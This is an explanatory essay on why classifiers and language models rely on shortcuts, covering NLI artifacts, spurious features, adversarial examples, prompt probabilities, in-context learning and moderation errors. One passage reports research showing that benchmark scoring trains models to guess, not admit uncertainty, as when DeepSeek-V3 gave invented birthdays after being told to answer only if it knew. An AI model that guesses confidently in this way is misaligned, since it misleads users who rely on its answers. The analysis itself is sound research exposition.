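These experiments are old, and today's language models are far better at natural language inference. Many also do the task from a prompt, without separate training on MNLI. The cues still matter, but measuring how much takes more care.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) measures how much of their above-chance accuracy models keep when all the nouns are removed from test sentences. For example, Mistral Large 3 scored 80.7% on intact MNLI pairs and about 50% without nouns. Chance is 33%, so it kept 36% of its above-chance accuracy. Models that answered without reasoning first kept 36–72% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, a dataset built by asking people to write hypotheses that strong models would misclassify. Model size made little difference.

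The models might have remembered MNLI from their pretraining. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new pairs, with premises that people wrote after 1 September 2026. With the nouns removed, all eight language models kept more of their accuracy on pairs in the style of MNLI than on pairs written to avoid its cues. The advantage reversed when the experimenters instead removed the short grammatical words that carry many of the cues.

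This shows that the cues are enough for current models to beat chance when much of the meaning is gone. It doesn't show that the models depend on the cues when the nouns are there. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis think their results show more about the benchmark than about the models. The one model that reasoned before answering, Grok 4.7, kept about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%), though they tested it on only 400 pairs from each task.

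Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, tested models for mistakes on complete sentences. On HANS, three open models scored between 65.5% and 76.2% with no examples in the prompt, well above chance but well below the linguists' 97%. Sun and colleagues then built pairs in which several cues pointed towards entailment. With three cues, GPT-5.1 scored 87.9% when allowed to reason first. With five cues, it scored 57.1% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 63.4%. Both models have since been superseded.

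The five-cue result may overstate the problem, because its neutral pairs depend on a pronoun. The premise describes a constable with a name such as Alex, and the hypothesis is about what "he" might have done. Sun and colleagues label this neutral because the premise doesn't establish that Alex is a man. Many readers would take "he" to mean Alex anyway and answer "entailment". A model that always did so would get every neutral pair wrong and could score at most 67%. None of the six models tested with five cues scored higher than that, so part of the drop may come from a disagreement about the intended label.

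Some shortcuts come from pretraining rather than a labelled dataset. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), models had to label facts about people using only a short text. When the text contradicted what a model might remember about a famous name, no model answered from memory. But GPT-5.6 Luna labelled Sheryl Crow's occupation as entertainment when the text mentioned only long walks and a vegetable garden. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash made no mistakes of this kind.

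Having a language model write the training sentences doesn't remove annotation artifacts, either. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a hypothesis-only BERT trained on the crowdworkers' sentences in SNLI scored 72% on other SNLI hypotheses and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4. GPT-4's sentences therefore seem to contain similar artifacts, perhaps stronger ones.

### When does a feature belong to the intended process?

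"Posting" clearly has no place in a classifier of religious texts. "Not" is a harder case, because it often does change whether one sentence contradicts another. Counting how often a word goes with a label can't show whether a classifier should use the word. Causal accounts are based instead on what would happen to the correct label if somebody changed only that word.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy world of restaurant reviews, in which every sentence has a subject, a verb and a description. Slightly simplified, its causal diagram is:

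"the pizza" ← the reviewer's tastes → "was delicious" → positive label

The arrows run from causes to effects. The reviewer's tastes influence both what the review is about and how it describes the food, but only the description determines the label. If reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" predicts a positive label. But changing "pizza" to "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" doesn't change the label.

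Eisenstein represents the strength of this link as a number α between −1 and 1. If half the reviews are about pizza and half about sushi, the share of pizza reviews that are positive is (1 + α)/2. With α at 0.8, a classifier that used only the subject would be right 90% of the time. Among reviewers with the opposite tastes, α would be −0.8 and the same classifier would be right 10% of the time. The word "delicious" is a much safer feature for a classifier to use, because people's tastes vary more than the meanings of words do.

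Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this into a requirement on a classifier f. Let Z be something that should not affect its output, such as the genre of a film when the task is to predict a reviewer's star rating. X(z) is the text the reviewer would have written if the genre had been z and all else had stayed the same. The classifier is counterfactually invariant to Z if

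f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all z and z′. A classifier fails this requirement if swapping Adam Sandler's name for Hugh Grant's changes the rating it predicts.

Z can become linked to the label in two ways that have nothing to do with the intended task. Z and the label may share a cause, for instance if fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings to everything. The way the data was selected may also create the link. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many. Horror will then predict high ratings in the dataset, even if most horror films are bad.

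Nobody can observe the same reviewer writing the same review about a different genre, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that developers can check in ordinary data. The right condition depends on whether the text causes the label. A star rating reflects an opinion that came before the text, so predictions for reviews with the same true rating should not vary with genre. When the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review was helpful, and a shared cause links genre to the votes, predictions across all reviews should not vary with genre. Enforcing the wrong condition can discard useful information, and meeting the right one does not guarantee that a prediction would stay the same if the genre changed.

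This direction helps explain what went wrong in SNLI. A user of an NLI classifier has two sentences and wants to know the label that follows from them. In SNLI, workers were given the label first and wrote a hypothesis to fit it, so the label caused the hypothesis. The workers' habits, such as writing "not", are therefore part of S but not of I.

Not everyone uses causation to decide which correlations are spurious. Gardner and colleagues argued in 2021 that in language tasks every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because context can always reverse a word's meaning. Eisenstein replies that such correlations are almost impossible to avoid. Removing them all from the toy world would require positive reviews to be split evenly between negated and plain sentences, and negative reviews to be split the same way. Even then, adding "not" would change the label. *Are All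 Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes the related point that the correct label depends on many features that researchers call spurious, so a classifier shouldn't ignore them.

For "not", it seems best to say that the intended process uses the word, but only together with the premise. The causal account leaves that kind of decision to people. Veitch and colleagues say that each analyst must judge whether a dependency is spurious, and Eisenstein concludes that no useful definition is possible without knowledge of the task. In the terms used here, nobody can identify a shortcut from S alone, because it is a shortcut only relative to I.

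*UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model for part of this judgement. The language model reads batches of training texts without their labels, proposes surface patterns that are common but not logically necessary for the task, and writes a true-or-false test for each pattern. This makes the search much faster, but someone still has to check that the language model's interpretation of the task matches the user's.

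### When the model is at fault

Eisenstein's toy world also gives a clear example of a modelling error. Suppose that "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" are equally common in the training reviews and that every label is correct. Nothing is wrong with S. Now suppose the model gives each word a score, adds up the scores and labels a review positive if the total is above zero.

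No set of scores can get all four right. "Was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing" need totals above zero, so the four words together must add up to more than zero. But "wasn't delicious" and "was disappointing" use the same four words and need totals below zero, so the words must also add up to less than zero. Adding a constant to every review's total doesn't help. The model can get at most three of the four right, however much data it is trained on. To get all four, it has to take account of words in combination.

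Overfitting is another modelling error, in which a model learns patterns that occur by chance in its training sample. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 SNLI hypotheses containing "Nobody", all labelled as contradictions, and five containing "Opposing", all labelled as entailments. Each word appeared with only one label, but the 52 examples are stronger evidence about S than the five.

If a word is unrelated to the three labels, the probability that it goes with the same label five times out of five is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or about 1.2%. Among a thousand such words, about 12 would match one label perfectly by chance. For 52 out of 52, the probability is practically zero. A classifier that gives "opposing" a large weight may well be making a modelling error, while one that relies on "Nobody" is following a real pattern in how the workers wrote.

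Testing on new sentences from the same process can distinguish the two. If "opposing" predicts the label only by accident, a classifier that relies on it will do worse on new hypotheses from the same workers, but one that relies on "Nobody" will do just as well. Held-out data is therefore good for detecting overfitting but almost useless for detecting specification errors, as the 94% accuracy in the newsgroup case shows.

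### Adversarial examples: features or bugs?

Adversarial examples are a harder test of the distinction. These are inputs that somebody has altered very slightly to make a classifier give the wrong label. For example, an altered photo of a dog might still look like a dog to people but get the label "cat". Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these errors, which look like malfunctions, come from real patterns in the data that predict the label well but are too faint or strange for people to notice.

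In their main experiment, they took a training image, say of a dog, and picked another class, say "cat". They changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier classified it as a cat, and then changed its label to "cat". They did this to the whole training set, so every image looked mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on unaltered photos with the correct labels.

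The new classifier did fairly well, although it should have learned nothing useful about real cats if the tiny changes had only exploited quirks of the first classifier. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, and on a restricted version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photos.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
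| Altered, with the new class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each class always changed to the same other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, if every dog gets the label "cat", the visible features of dogs predict "cat" in training but give the wrong answer on ordinary photos. The new classifier could be right 43.7% of the time only by using the faint patterns, so those patterns must also exist in ordinary photos of cats.

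On this account, an adversarial example causes a specification error, in the broad sense of S that includes the choice of inputs. The training data links the faint patterns to the labels, and the classifier learns that link, but the user never meant those patterns to count. This is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability a "human" phenomenon. They add that no explanation of a model can be both faithful and meaningful to people while the model relies on such patterns.

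Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that other adversarial examples are ordinary malfunctions. The usual method of making them tends to add real features of the target class. Nakkiran changed the method so that an image would fool one classifier but not ten others trained on the same data. In two versions of the experiment, images made in the usual way also fooled a newly trained classifier 52.1% and 82.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% and 1.7% for Nakkiran's images.

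Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment. A classifier trained on the new images classified only 2.5% or 2.8% of ordinary photos correctly, well below the 10% expected from guessing. Because the alterations contained nothing useful, it had learned to associate the visible features with the wrong labels. These alterations exploit a quirk of one trained network that is not in the data, so the mistakes they cause are modelling errors.

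A second demonstration used images that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can separate these even after very large changes to the pixels. But when Nakkiran trained a large network until it fitted nearly every training label, including the wrong ones, a tiny change could flip its prediction on almost any test image. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data, so the fragility came from overfitting to the wrong labels.

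Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results. They had claimed only that useful faint patterns are partly responsible for adversarial examples, so some would remain even if every bug were fixed. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's images failed to fool other networks, as they would expect of alterations without real features. Another exchange, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, concerns whether the relabelled images merely let the new classifier copy the old one. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the experiment also works when the two classifiers have different designs, so any copying must involve useful features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. That explanation would put more of the fault with the model.

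Both sides seem to be right about the examples they built, so an adversarial example can involve either kind of error. Testing whether it also fools other models trained on the same data can help show which kind it is, since those models could all learn a pattern in the data but would not share a quirk of one network.

All of this evidence comes from images, and it may not carry over to text, because a word can't change by an amount too small to see, as a pixel can. The nearest equivalent in game chat might be an odd spelling or an invisible character that makes the classifier label a harmless message toxic. That could be a quirk of one model or a real pattern in the training data, for instance if players who misspell words to get around a filter are usually being abusive.

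## When a prompt defines a different task

An operator who classifies messages with a prompt has no table of labels to inspect. The model's pretraining, which has little to do with labels, defines part of the task.

### What pretraining specifies

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product:

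p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Suppose the operator takes a model that has only been pretrained and gives it the helicopter message, followed by "Is this message toxic?" The training penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how such a text would continue in the training documents. Some documents would continue with "yes" or "no", and others with another survey question, a list of options to tick or a joke from a forum. Even the documents that answer the question record the opinions of writers who never saw the operator's rule.

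At this stage, S is how people continue texts like the prompt, while I is how the operator labels the message. If most people who discuss such messages online call any swearing toxic, a model that answers "yes" to a message with swearing follows S accurately.

This fits Holtzman's view that models mostly do well what developers trained them to do, and that users misunderstand what that was. One of the thesis's main examples comes from text generation, where researchers often had models search for the most probable continuation, assuming that probable text would be good text. When GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, continued a story about English-speaking unicorns this way, it soon repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Text that people write is much less predictable than that, so finding the most probable text was the wrong goal.

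Some of Holtzman's evidence points to a modelling error instead. If GPT-2's probabilities had matched its training text, drawing each word at random from them should have produced ordinary prose, but it produced gibberish. Holtzman attributes this to the tens of thousands of unlikely words that together get too much probability. If the excess adds up to 3%, a 200-word passage will contain about six words that don't belong. Holtzman's remedy, nucleus sampling, corrects M by drawing only from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.95.

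The repetition is probably also a modelling error, at least partly. GPT-2 gave a phrase such as "I don't know" a higher probability each time it recurred, and Holtzman counts such loops among the distortions that a model's design introduces. The thesis that users often misread probabilities seems right, but a bad output can come from both a misreading and a poor fit.

### Three readings of one probability

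Even a perfectly trained model can mislead a user who misinterprets its probabilities. In *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, Wagner and Abend (2025) use a biased coin to distinguish three meanings that a probability might have. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but people who write about coin tosses mention heads 80% of the time. The last column of the table applies the same meanings to the helicopter message, which the operator would call toxic one time in five.

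| Meaning | Question | Probability of heads | Probability of "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | How often would a text continue this way? | 0.8 | depends on how people write about such messages |
| Response | Which single answer is best? | 1 | 0 |
| Event | How likely is this to be true? | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Completion probabilities reflect writers' biases. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

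Mixing up these meanings can make a sound model look faulty. Hu and Levy (2023) compared the probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" with its probability after a prompt that quoted the same words and asked which word was most likely to come next. They assumed that an ideal model would give the same probabilities in both cases. Wagner and Abend argue that they should differ. If "are" follows the phrase in 70% of texts, its probability as a completion should be 0.7. But "are" is also the best answer to the question, so its probability as an answer should be close to 1.

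The same confusion can affect moderation. An operator might act on a message only if the probability of "yes" is above 0.9, treating it as the chance that the message is toxic. But a model trained to give the best answer could give "yes" a probability of 0.99 for a message that the operator would call toxic 60% of the time.

The operator could instead ask the model to state a probability in words, such as "60%". Of the uses they consider, Wagner and Abend think only this one aims at event probabilities. However, the stated percentages may not add up to 100, and the order of the options can affect the answer. Wagner and Abend also describe what ideal models should output, but a real model's 0.83 may not fit any of the three meanings exactly, so the operator still has to compare such scores with messages that people have labelled.

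### When synonyms split the probability

A prompted model may also divide its probability among different ways of saying the same thing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a man should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible choice, but much of the probability may go to "bathtub", which isn't an option. "Whirlpool bath" can then receive less probability than "puddle".

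Labels can compete in the same way. Suppose the operator's prompt ends with "This message is", and the model gives these probabilities for the next word after the helicopter message:

| toxic | harmless | fine | okay | anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

If the operator's software compares only "toxic" with "harmless", it will label the message toxic, even though "harmless", "fine" and "okay" have a total probability of 0.50. The model may be perfectly accurate about how people would finish the sentence. The error is in the specification, which compares the probabilities of two words although the operator wanted to know which of two meanings was more likely.

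Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by measuring how much the question raises the probability of each option. They divide the option's probability after the question, x, by its probability after a short generic prompt for the same kind of task, x_domain:

PMI(x, y) = log [P(y | x) / P(y | x_domain)]

This method is called domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI). For common-sense questions, the generic prompt is just "? the answer is:".

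Suppose "puddle" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00005 after the generic prompt, while "whirlpool bath" has probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.000001. The question makes "puddle" 20 times as likely and "whirlpool bath" 200 times as likely. Their PMI scores are 3.0 and 5.3, so PMI selects "whirlpool bath", even though "puddle" is five times as probable after the question.

Holtzman and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 and GPT-3 without changing the models. At every model size, PMI gave the best or joint best score on more than 60% of the datasets. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 on some of them. "Average per token", a common alternative, averages the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens so that long answers aren't penalized for their length.

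| Task | Highest probability | Average per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday causes and effects (COPA) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| School science (OpenBookQA) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| Positive or negative sentiment (SST-2) | 63.6% | 63.6% | 71.4% |
| Types of question (TREC) | 47.2% | 25.4% | 58.4% |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
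| Continuing a passage (HellaSwag) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

Changing only how answers were read from GPT-3's probabilities raised its accuracy on OpenBookQA by almost 25 percentage points. The model already contained the information, so more training would not have been the obvious fix.

It is less clear that competition between synonyms explains these gains. Holtzman and colleagues tested this with COPA, which has questions such as whether a bar closed because "it was crowded" or because "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, making the second wording roughly 55 times less probable. The researchers then reversed the question and had the model predict "the bar closed" after each cause. The predicted words were then the same for every cause, so synonyms could no longer compete, and the log-probability was about −12 after both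 "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM".

Reversing all the questions raised the ordinary method's accuracy in only four of the eight models, by 1 to 4 points. The largest GPT-3's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, well short of the 89.2% that PMI achieved on the original questions. If competition were the main problem, the reversal should have brought the ordinary method up to the level of PMI. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the reversed questions sound less natural. They may be right, but the experiment supports competition as the explanation less strongly than they conclude.

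Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition could change the result. They subtract the total probability of the listed options from 1. If the remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two options, no set of synonyms can change the result. With "whirlpool bath" at 0.55 and "puddle" at 0.35, the remainder is 0.10. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "puddle" would reach only 0.45. For the helicopter message, the remainder is 0.50 and the gap is 0.10, so competition could have changed the label.

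The easiest way to reduce the remainder is to list the options in the prompt. With lettered options and one worked example, all six models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested put nearly all the probability on the listed options. But a list doesn't indicate which option is right, and accuracy didn't always improve. Two models without instruction tuning, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate with the prompts that led them to put the least probability on the options.

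PMI also generally made the strongest instruction-tuned models less accurate. One weakness is that it lowers the score of answers that are often correct. If most game chat is harmless, "harmless" will be probable even after the generic prompt, and dividing by that probability discards useful information. An operator who uses a modern instruction-tuned model and lists the labels probably doesn't need the correction, though the few stray answers that Fuchs and colleagues found on Twitch suggest that checking for words outside the list is still worthwhile.

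### Examples as clues to the task

Operators can also put labelled messages, called demonstrations, in the prompt. The model can learn a task from these without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues trace this ability to the structure of ordinary documents. A short biography usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of document the text comes from. The prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" doesn't look much like a biography, but it gives enough evidence of the pattern for GPT-3 to make "Polish" the most probable next word.

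Xie and colleagues call the hidden pattern a concept. The model's prediction is then an average over all concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

If there are only a few concepts, the integral is a sum. Suppose there are two, a broad rule under which people label swearing at an object toxic 90% of the time, and a narrow rule under which they do so 10% of the time. Pretraining has made the broad rule more familiar, so it starts with a probability of 0.8. Without demonstrations, the probability of "toxic" for the helicopter message is:

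0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The operator now adds a demonstration in which a player swears at a tower and the label is "not toxic". This label has a probability of 0.1 under the broad rule and 0.9 under the narrow one. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the narrow rule rises from 0.2 to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 0.69. The table shows the effect of a second such demonstration.

| Demonstrations | Probability of the narrow rule | Probability of "toxic" |
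|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

On this account, the first wrong label was a specification error, and the demonstrations repaired it by changing S.

Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, prediction accuracy approaches the best possible as the number of demonstrations grows. They assume that the model fits its pretraining text exactly, and that each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that moves between unseen states and produces a token at each step. The concept in the prompt must also occur in pretraining, and each demonstration must give more information about the concept than the model loses through the unnatural jumps between demonstrations, such as the one from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

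They then trained small models on artificial text with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, but in-context learning failed when the prompt used concepts that were not in the training text. Rearranging the same four demonstrations also changed accuracy by 10–40%. If real models work similarly, an operator with a very unusual rule may not be able to convey it with any number of demonstrations.

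Later research has loosened some of these limits. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a 2023 survey, describes work that removed Xie and colleagues' more restrictive assumptions. It also describes an experiment in which transformers, the usual design for language models, handled kinds of function that were absent from their pretraining data.

Other researchers doubt that in-context learning is Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must have if the order of its examples carries no information. In the example above, the probability of "toxic" is 0.14 after two demonstrations. A third could raise or lower it, but the average of the possible new values, weighted by their probabilities, must still be 0.14. If a model's predictions drift in a predictable direction, it isn't doing exact Bayesian inference. Xie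 and colleagues' formula is therefore best treated as an approximation.

To study which parts of a demonstration matter, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 demonstrations and replaced the correct labels with random ones. They tested six language models, each used in two ways, on a total of 26 datasets. Random labels usually lowered scores by no more than 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks.

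Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the texts in the demonstrations with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3–16 points in most of the cases the researchers examined. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered them by 5–16 points when models predicted labels directly from texts. Demonstrations that contained only texts or only labels were about as useful as none, or worse. Min and colleagues conclude that demonstrations mostly show a model what the texts, labels and format look like, and that the link between texts and labels comes largely from pretraining.

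This result may not apply to the operator, who is using labels to show that swearing at towers is allowed. The datasets in this experiment mostly have one natural labelling. A model that has seen many film reviews can guess that "positive" goes with praise, and random labels don't point to any other rule. In the operator's case, the same messages could appear under either the broad or the narrow rule, so only the labels can show which one the operator means.

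The averages also include some large effects. Random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial phrases, and labels that were always wrong lowered its score by nearly 10 points on classification tasks. Min and colleagues also mention a later study in which Kim and colleagues (2022) reversed the labels and found a substantial drop in classification performance. So models do use demonstration labels, but an operator can't count on a handful of them to override what a model learned in pretraining.

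### Falsehoods learned from people

A language model may give a false answer because it failed to learn from its training text, or because it learned a falsehood that people often write. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) illustrates both with GPT-3. Asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812, but the correct answer is 152,643. The training text presumably doesn't support 14812, so this is a modelling error. Asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. Many people say this, so a model trained to predict what people write should give that answer a high probability. Lin and colleagues call specification errors of this kind imitative falsehoods.

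They wrote 817 questions to bring out such falsehoods, on subjects ranging from health and law to conspiracy theories. The best version of GPT-3 answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the openly available GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

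Imitation would explain this trend, because larger models fit their training text better. But Lin and colleagues had chosen 437 of the questions by discarding those that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right. They might have ended up with questions whose phrasing happened to confuse large models. They made three checks:

| Check | Expected if phrasing is to blame | Expected if imitation is to blame | Result |
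|---|---|---|---|
| Change one to three words to make an ordinary trivia question of the same form | Large models still do badly | Large models do well | Truthfulness rose with size, and the largest GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J did well |
| Paraphrase the original questions | Scores improve | Scores stay low | Scores did not change much |
| Test GPT-Neo/J, which played no part in choosing the questions | The trend weakens or disappears | The trend remains | The largest models were again less truthful |

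These checks are a good example of how to tell the two errors apart. The trivia questions keep the form but remove the misconception, and the paraphrases change the form of the questions that contain it. The falsehoods were associated with the misconception rather than the form. Lin and colleagues admit that they can't easily rule out other weaknesses related to the questions' meaning.

The scoring may also exaggerate the advantage of small models, because any answer that avoids a false statement counts as truthful, even "No comment". Larger models gave more informative answers than smaller ones. The best GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the person. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version that used answers Lin and colleagues had written, so vague replies can't fully explain the result.

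### How later training changes the task

Most operators now use instruction-tuned models. Wagner and Abend point out that the helpful responses used for instruction tuning come from a different distribution from the pretraining text. S therefore changes from how people would continue a text to how a helpful writer would respond to an instruction.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback changes S again. Developers usually combine the reward for preferred responses with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. If p₀ is the earlier model's distribution, r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, the best distribution under this objective is:

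p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the earlier model gives the helicopter message a 0.6 probability of being toxic, and raters' preferences give the answer "toxic" a reward 1 point higher than "not toxic". If β is 0.5, the odds of "toxic" rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e², or about 11, a probability of 0.92. If β is 0.1, the probability is practically 1. Neither probability is the share of people who would call the message toxic. If the raters disliked all swearing, this training would also move the model further from the operator's rule while improving its fit to S.

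The experiments on synonyms, demonstrations and common misconceptions mostly used models without this later training, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The explanations they gave have held up better. Lin and colleagues predicted that making models larger would do little by itself to improve truthfulness, and that changing the training objective would do more. Kalai and colleagues (2025) report that learning from human or AI feedback has since reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' answers, as it should if these are specification errors.

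But later training can also introduce specification errors. Kalai and colleagues observe that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores, so developers who train models to do well on benchmarks are training them to guess. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

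This example probably contains both errors. The choice to answer at all may follow the grading rule that developers trained for, even though the user asked for something else. The wrong dates themselves are more likely to be modelling errors. Kalai and colleagues show why such errors are hard to avoid by using a model's probabilities to sort statements into valid and invalid ones, and deriving a lower limit on how often the model generates invalid ones:

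error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (number of valid statements)/(number of errors) − δ

Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and the misclassification rate comes from a test in which half the statements are valid. If a birthday never appears in the training text, the model can do no better than chance, so that rate is about 1/2. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the fraction is tiny. The limit is then close to 1 for a well-calibrated model, even if its training text contains no falsehoods. This is an important exception to Holtzman's view that models mostly do well what developers trained them to do.

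Guessing could also affect moderation. An operator might tell a model to answer "unsure" when a message could be aimed at either a teammate or a helicopter. If the model's training never rewarded "unsure", it may choose a label anyway. Kalai and colleagues want the makers of widely used benchmarks to stop penalising answers like "unsure". If a correct answer earned 1 point, "unsure" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost 3, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

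Changing the reward for "unsure" would not determine which rule the model applies when it does choose a label. Casanova and colleagues argue that models from 2026 keep their own concept of toxicity, so a prompt can still fail to convey the operator's rule. Experiments with vague prompts or mismatched definitions can measure how often this happens.

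## What an explanation of one prediction can show

An operator who finds the helicopter message labelled toxic can check which words the label depended on. Those words alone don't identify the kind of error, because both modelling errors and specification errors can make a model rely on the wrong word. To tell them apart, the operator also needs to know what the intended process requires and what the specified process contains.

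### Three premises

A diagnosis based on an explanation is an argument with three premises:

1. The label depended on a certain feature of the text, such as a word. The explanation provides this.
2. In the intended process, that feature should not have led to this label. The user judges this from knowledge of the task.
3. The training data or the prompt links the feature to the label, or fails to. Somebody has to look this up.

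Suppose an explanation shows that the label "toxic" depended on the word "fucking", and the operator thinks swearing at an object is harmless. This shows a mismatch between M and I, but not where it arose. The operator then looks up the training messages in which players swear at objects. If the annotators marked most of them toxic, the wrong label is a specification error. If they marked most of them harmless, it is a modelling error.

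An odd word in an explanation looks like a malfunction, so readers may be tempted not to look it up in the training data. The word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier looked like a malfunction until Ribeiro and colleagues counted how often it appeared in the atheism messages.

A count can't replace the explanation, because a model may ignore a pattern in its training data. In MNLI, "never" goes with contradiction more often than chance would predict, but this doesn't show that a model trained on MNLI uses the word. To test whether a model uses a pattern, *UNMASK* has a language model rewrite sentences to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, then measures how far the probability of the linked label falls. BERT used nine of the ten patterns tested, and RoBERTa, a later model of similar design, used six. Neither used the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or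 "no" in the hypothesis, although it multiplied the odds of a contradiction by about ten.

With a prompted model, the operator first has to decide whether the model's earlier training counts as part of S, and then has to read the prompt instead of counting labels.

### The smallest set of words that changes the label

Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014), define an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal changes the label. Let C(D) be the label that a classifier gives to a document D, and let D\E be the document without any of the words in a set E. Then E explains the label if:

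- every word in E occurs in D;
- C(D\E) ≠ C(D);
- removing only some of the words in E would leave the label unchanged.

The last condition keeps out words that make no difference. Without it, a set containing every word in the document might count as an explanation.

Suppose a simple classifier starts from a score of −0.3 and adds 1.2 for "fucking", 0.9 for "kill", 0 for "the" and −0.2 for "helicopter". The total for the helicopter message is 1.6. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns this into a probability of 0.83. The classifier labels a message toxic if the score is above zero, which is the same as a probability above 0.5.

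| Words removed | Score | Probability of "toxic" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.6 | 0.83 | toxic |
| "fucking" | 0.4 | 0.60 | toxic |
| "kill" | 0.7 | 0.67 | toxic |
| "fucking" and "kill" | −0.5 | 0.38 | not toxic |

The explanation is the pair of words "fucking" and "kill". An operator who deleted one word at a time and looked only at the label would have found no explanation.

Checking every possible set takes too long for most documents. A page with 100 different words has about 75 million sets of five. Martens and Provost therefore use a search that tries the most promising sets first:

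1. Remove each word on its own and record the new score. Any word that changes the label is an explanation.
2. Take the set whose removal has moved the score furthest towards the other label, and try adding each remaining word to it.
3. Skip any set that contains an explanation already found.
4. Repeat the second and third steps up to a fixed number of times.

For the helicopter message, the search first removes each of the four words in turn. Removing "fucking" lowers the score most, so the search next removes pairs that include it and finds the pair "fucking" and "kill".

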